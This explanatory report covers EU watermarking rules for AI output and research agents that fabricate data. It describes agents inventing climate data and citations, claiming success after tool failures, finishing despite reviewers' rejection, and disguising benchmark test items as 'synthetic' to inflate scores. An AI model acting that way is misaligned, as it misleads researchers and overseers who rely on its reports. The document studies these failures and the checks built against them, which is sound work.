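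Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that free-form text needs only one layer of marking, because it can't hold metadata, and that text under 200 tokens needs no watermark. A limit of this kind makes sense, because detection with the simple scheme above was poor at 50 tokens and only fairly good at 200. But a false measurement or an invented quotation can fit in a text that short, and so may carry no watermark.

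The code also requires providers to offer a way to detect their marks, free of charge in most cases. By 2 February 2027, they must make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared service or information in the content that identifies the right detector. Until then, an agent has to try each provider's detector separately. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images, and their errors are independent, about 1% of unmarked images would trigger at least one detector.

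Signatories also promise to keep existing metadata when their systems transform someone else's content, as far as technically feasible, and to prohibit users from stripping it. This should help agents recognise synthetic pictures that would otherwise lose their label through carelessness, such as a picture of a flood that a hydrologist generates for a lecture and someone else reposts. A provider that breaks the law risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, but a forger can still ignore the terms of use or choose a generator that adds no marks.

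The rules don't require companies to label what their systems generated before 2 August 2026, so the machine-written pages already in web archives will stay unmarked.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2026, as Paul, Weiss summarise them, also exclude some data that agents depend on, namely source code, data labels and messages between machines, on the grounds that no person is meant to read and act on them. That reasoning suits a law meant to protect people from deception. But if one program invents a gauge reading and sends it to another, the message may need no mark, which would leave the second program with no signature or watermark to check.

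## Scientific agents that invent their own data

A research agent can invent data it was supposed to collect, such as a gauge reading. Research agents download measurements, run simulations and write reports on the results, and any of these steps can fail. Two groups that build such agents have published accounts of what their systems did when a step failed or the agent skipped it.

### Random numbers after a failed download

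Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AWARE*, list 28 incidents from four Earth-science agents that their group built. In two of these systems, when the agent failed to download a climate model's output, it generated random numbers and stored them under that model's name. Climate-model output is itself synthetic, but these numbers were fabricated because the model had never produced them.

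In another run, an agent tried every route it had to an archive and failed, the last time at a payment page that no agent could get past. It invented the missing data and carried on, and a person noticed only when reading the final answer. In a literature review, 7 of the 21 DOIs (permanent codes that identify publications) that an agent cited had never appeared in its search results, though some may belong to real papers that the model remembered from training. Kuznetsov and colleagues warn that the incidents are illustrations, not a sample, so they don't show how often such incidents happen.

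DREAMS, an agent that runs materials simulations, made similar mistakes. The University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness*, a web page about the system, lists five kinds that recurred in an early version. The agent reported results that no simulation had produced, and it made up inputs for later steps. It calculated numbers itself instead of using a tool. It reported success when a tool had reported failure, and it reused old results that were no longer valid.

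An invented input can be harder to spot than an invented result, because the final number still comes from a simulation the agent actually ran.

### How a guess turns into evidence

An agent that writes down an invented value may later treat it as a finding. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows how this can happen with a simple game. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings of the expert's choices and their results, but the recordings leave out what the expert knew.

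The model predicts well as long as it only watches. If the expert opens box 1, the model correctly infers that the prize is there. With $\theta$ for the box that holds the prize and $a$ for the box that the player opens, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta=1\mid a=1)=\frac{1\times\frac12}{1\times\frac12+0\times\frac12}=1$$

In the calculation, 1 is the chance that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1, and 0 is the chance that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 2.

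Now the model plays the game itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. If it then interprets its own choice as it would the expert's, the same formula makes it certain that the prize is in box 1, although the real probability is still one half. If it had picked box 2, it would have been just as certain about box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Unlike an agent that programs a delusion box to increase its reward, the model gains nothing from it.

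Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as *interventions*, written $do(a)$, and not as observations. The model chose without knowing where the prize was, so it was equally likely to pick box 1 in either case:

$$P(\theta=1\mid do(a=1))=\frac{\frac12\times\frac12}{\frac12\times\frac12+\frac12\times\frac12}=\frac12$$

The model can still learn from what it sees when it opens the box, but not from the fact that it opened it.

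The delusion can grow even when the evidence is against it. Ortega and colleagues simulated a model imitating an expert who plays five slot machines. One machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the model picks machine 3 and treats this as an expert's choice, its odds that machine 3 is the best, rather than any one of the others, rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. If machine 3 then doesn't pay, the odds fall by a factor of 0.75/0.25 = 3. The model's odds on machine 3 therefore double each time it picks that machine and loses.

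A model that made this mistake settled on the wrong machine in two of three simulated runs, each 20 rounds long. A model that treated its choices as interventions was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three.

Language models are exposed to this problem because they process their own sentences and those written by others as one continuous text. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that lacks information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Once the guess is in the text, the model continues as if Maxwell were the author, because people who wrote such sentences in the training data usually knew who the author was.

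This is a better explanation of why an invented value persists than of why an agent invents one. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the model's observations reveal the hidden information, and an error message after a failed download reveals that the data is missing. Neither they nor Douglas and colleagues tested research agents like those that made up climate data.

Training can teach a model the difference between its own actions and an expert's. In the method Ortega and colleagues propose, the model predicts what an expert would do and then takes an action of its own. The expert then reveals the better action, and training moves the model's prediction towards it. The game continues from the model's own action. This method requires an expert who knows the hidden facts and is available during training. They called learning this distinction from recordings alone an open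 problem.

Douglas and colleagues instead trained a small model further on the results of its own attempts to open a padlock with 15 switches. The model had first learned the task from recordings of experts. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, but the other five varied, and only the experts knew how to set those. The further training reduced a measure of the gap between the model's predicted and actual chances of success from 1.39 to 0.18. The model found the right code only slightly more often (17.1% of the time, up from 16.3%), because it still had no information about the five that varied.

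### Values that only a tool can create

Developers can apply the same principle outside the model by keeping a log that separates what the tools returned from what the agent wrote. The current version of DREAMS has such a log.

1. The agent asks a tool to run a calculation. It has to give a reason for every setting and state what the calculation is for, because the tool does not accept a request without them.
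2. The tool's result goes into a record with its settings, the agent's reasons and links to the earlier results it depends on. Each record has a unique reference, and only a tool call can create one.
3. People mark the settings that affect the answer most. For each of these, the agent must cite the record that its value came from. Software checks that the record exists and contains the same value.
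4. A supervising agent decides in advance which results the report must include, so that the agent cannot leave out an inconvenient one. Every number in the report needs a reference to a record.
5. A second language model, the judge, traces each number back through the records. It decides whether each source makes sense for the value, for example whether a test of one setting has wrongly supplied the value of another.

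To read a number from a raw output file, the agent has to supply the passage that contains it, and the tool checks the number against that passage. These checks are much stricter than searching all the data for a matching value, which accepted most of the untraceable numbers in *Beyond fabrication*. But an outdated result still matches its own record, so only the judge can catch it.

The Earth-science group added checks for the failures it had seen. *CMIP-Forge* (Pantiukhin, Shapkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reads an agent's code before it runs and blocks any code that assigns random numbers to a variable named after a climate model. Kuznetsov and colleagues report that this rule has already been triggered in practice. The rule seems to depend on the variable's name, so an agent that called the variable "data" might get past it.

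The group also compares every DOI in an agent's output with those that its searches returned. This check would have caught all seven DOIs that no search had returned. If a search for a dataset fails, CMIP-Forge receives an explicit failure message and cannot continue with made-up details. Another of the group's systems used to substitute invented climate averages when it couldn't reach the real ones, and cited real datasets as their source. Its tools must now report a failure and name what is missing. For this to work, the agent must be able to give "unknown" as its final answer.

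### How well the checks work

The Michigan developers tested the judge on 145 written cases, 62 legitimate and 83 convincing fakes. In some fakes, the agent had passed an invented number through a calculator to give it a tool record. The developers ran each case three times on each of five models and took the majority verdict. The table shows the three models with the clearest differences. The last two columns apply each model's error rates to 1,000 results, assuming that 20 are fabricated.

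| Judge | Fakes approved, of 83 | Legitimate cases flagged, of 62 | Fakes approved per 1,000 results | Legitimate results flagged per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 158 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 8 | 1.7 | 126 |

Sonnet 4.6 missed the fewest fabricated results, but if fabrication is rare, people would have to recheck about eight legitimate results for every fabricated one it caught. With Fable 5, they would have to recheck fewer than one.

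The judge's error rates are probably higher on new cases, because the developers adjusted its instructions using the same 145 cases. They also reread every disagreement and often concluded that the test case was wrong and the judge right. The test doesn't measure how often DREAMS fabricates results in real use, so the web page's claim that "the agent cannot fabricate results" is too strong. In one run, the judge used a modest share of the tokens, about 10%.

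Kuznetsov and colleagues report no measurements of how well their own checks work, but they cite an experiment in which a language model looked for planted flaws in research by AI agents. Its accuracy was 55% when it had only the finished paper and 82% when it also had the logs and code. This is good evidence that logs and code help a reviewer find flaws, but the reviewer's verdict also has to be binding.

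In CMIP-Forge, two reviewing models from different companies examined each analysis, but in five of the seven published examples, the agent finished without their approval. In four of these, it acknowledged a request to change its code but never submitted the new version. In the fifth, it sent the reviewers a few opening lines of code and a comment claiming that the rest had worked. Both reviewers rejected this, but the agent wrote its final answer anyway. The agent had done the real analysis earlier in the session, so the published numbers were not invented, but the reviewers had not seen the code behind them.

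The reviewers also made mistakes. When both raised the same false objection, the agent sometimes changed correct code. Pantiukhin and colleagues had tried to prevent this by giving the agent and the reviewers the minimum, average and maximum of each computed dataset, and by telling the agent to reject criticism that contradicted those figures. They now suggest adding a third agent that settles disputes by running small tests.

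### Testing a cited passage on its own

Matching a citation to a retrieved document shows that the agent had the document, but not that its answer came from it. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) asked three models to identify the sentences behind their answers, using five collections with 500 questions each. They then asked each question again with only those sentences as the source.

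GPT-4o gave the same answer 74% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 65% and Gemini 2 Flash 53%. Lin and colleagues say that roughly half of the passages failed the test, but by these averages 26% to 47% failed, depending on the model. All three models are older, and newer ones may do better. A passage that fails may also be relevant and only lack a sentence of context.

Their remedy, a program called BLIP, looks for a small set of sentences that is enough to reproduce the answer. It first narrows the document down to a short passage that works, then removes sentences until taking out any more would change the answer. Deleting sentences one at a time from the full document would give a similar result, but on documents of about 9,000 tokens that took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as asking the original question. BLIP costs about as much as asking the question once.

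The researchers work with journalists who extract officers' names from police records, some of which are dozens of pages long. With BLIP, a journalist can check a few sentences instead of the whole file.

Passing the test shows that a passage can be the basis for the model's answer, but it doesn't show that the answer is true. Given a sentence from one of the bixonimania preprints, the model would reproduce the false answer perfectly. If a model learned the answer in training, it may also give the same answer whatever passage it receives.

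### Test questions labelled as synthetic

Agents that choose training data can also misstate where it came from. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a raw language model and ten hours on one powerful processor to improve the model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. The agents could use any training data they found or made except the test questions. A model trained on the test questions can score well on them without being able to answer new ones.

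Another language model audited the agents' code and data. It flagged five of the agents added in an extended round of testing a total of 23 times for using test material. Some agents copied the questions openly. For example, MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science benchmark, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit.

Other agents disguised the material they copied. Kimi K2.5 described copied programming problems as "synthetic examples", and Claude Opus 4.6 added "_custom" to function names while leaving the problems and their tests unchanged. The questions were genuine test items, so a filter for invented content would have accepted them, as would a filter that relied on the label. The resulting score was misleading because it was supposed to measure how well the model handled questions it had not trained on.

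Comparing every training example with the test set would catch direct copies, whatever their label. It might miss a subtler method. Opus 4.6 found out which numbered questions the model got wrong, then wrote new training examples aimed at those failures.

Some agents may have used test material by mistake. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on part of a public dataset that was labelled "train" but contained the test questions. Opus 4.6 used a public collection that included problems derived from a test set. The agents did not cause the false or missing records of where this data came from.

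Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to break the rules. Their results are weak evidence for this, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags. Some agents had only a third as many runs as Opus 4.6, so comparing the counts directly isn't fair. The researchers acknowledge that the auditing model may have missed violations or raised false alarms.

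An agent can also lose track of a rule during a long task. Early in one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service. Hours later, after several failed attempts, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the model could process. Blocking the service would not have depended on the agent remembering the rule.

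### Errors in a correct log

A complete and accurate log can still contain wrong data, such as the reading of a jammed river gauge. Kuznetsov and colleagues found a similar fault in one climate model's rainfall files, which are labeled with the wrong unit. The right conversion appears only in a comment in the group's own code, after two earlier attempts that contradict each other.

A tool can also report success when it has delivered the wrong data. One of the group's tools stored a file covering June to August and later supplied it when asked for the whole year. The message to the agent said the retrieval had succeeded but didn't list the months the file covered. The incomplete file then became the standard for comparing several climate models. Kuznetsov and colleagues recommend that every delivery come with a list of what the agent requested, what it received and what is missing.

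Logs also don't show whether the agent chose the right data. In one case, an agent calculated future climate change by subtracting a reconstruction of past weather from a climate model's forecast. If the model always runs one degree too warm, a forecast three degrees above the reconstruction includes only two degrees of warming. The agent should have subtracted the same model's simulation of the past, which would contain the same error and cancel it out. Both datasets were genuine, and the log could have included every step.

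For more than two years, another of the group's systems swapped latitude and longitude when it looked up which species live in a place, so it retrieved real records from the wrong part of the world. When a deep-sea fish turned up in an answer about an inland garden, the language model explained it as a sign that the sea was near. Casual readers of such answers didn't notice the mistake, and someone eventually found it in the code.

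Tools that handle the data correctly by default can prevent some of these errors. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite a study in which agents solved about 5% of hydrology tasks at the first attempt when they wrote their own code, and 82% when they could use only tools that experts had checked. The study included only seven tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The group also wants datasets to include instructions that software can read, such as the correct units and which comparisons are valid. A checking program could then reject the faulty subtraction before it ran. Kuznetsov and colleagues propose testing this by giving the same agent data with and without the instructions and counting the errors that nobody would otherwise notice.

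Correct tools and better instructions would not help with a bad source. An agent that opened a bixonimania preprint, logged the visit and cited it accurately would pass the DOI check. The preprint could also have included an invented dataset with perfect instructions for using it.
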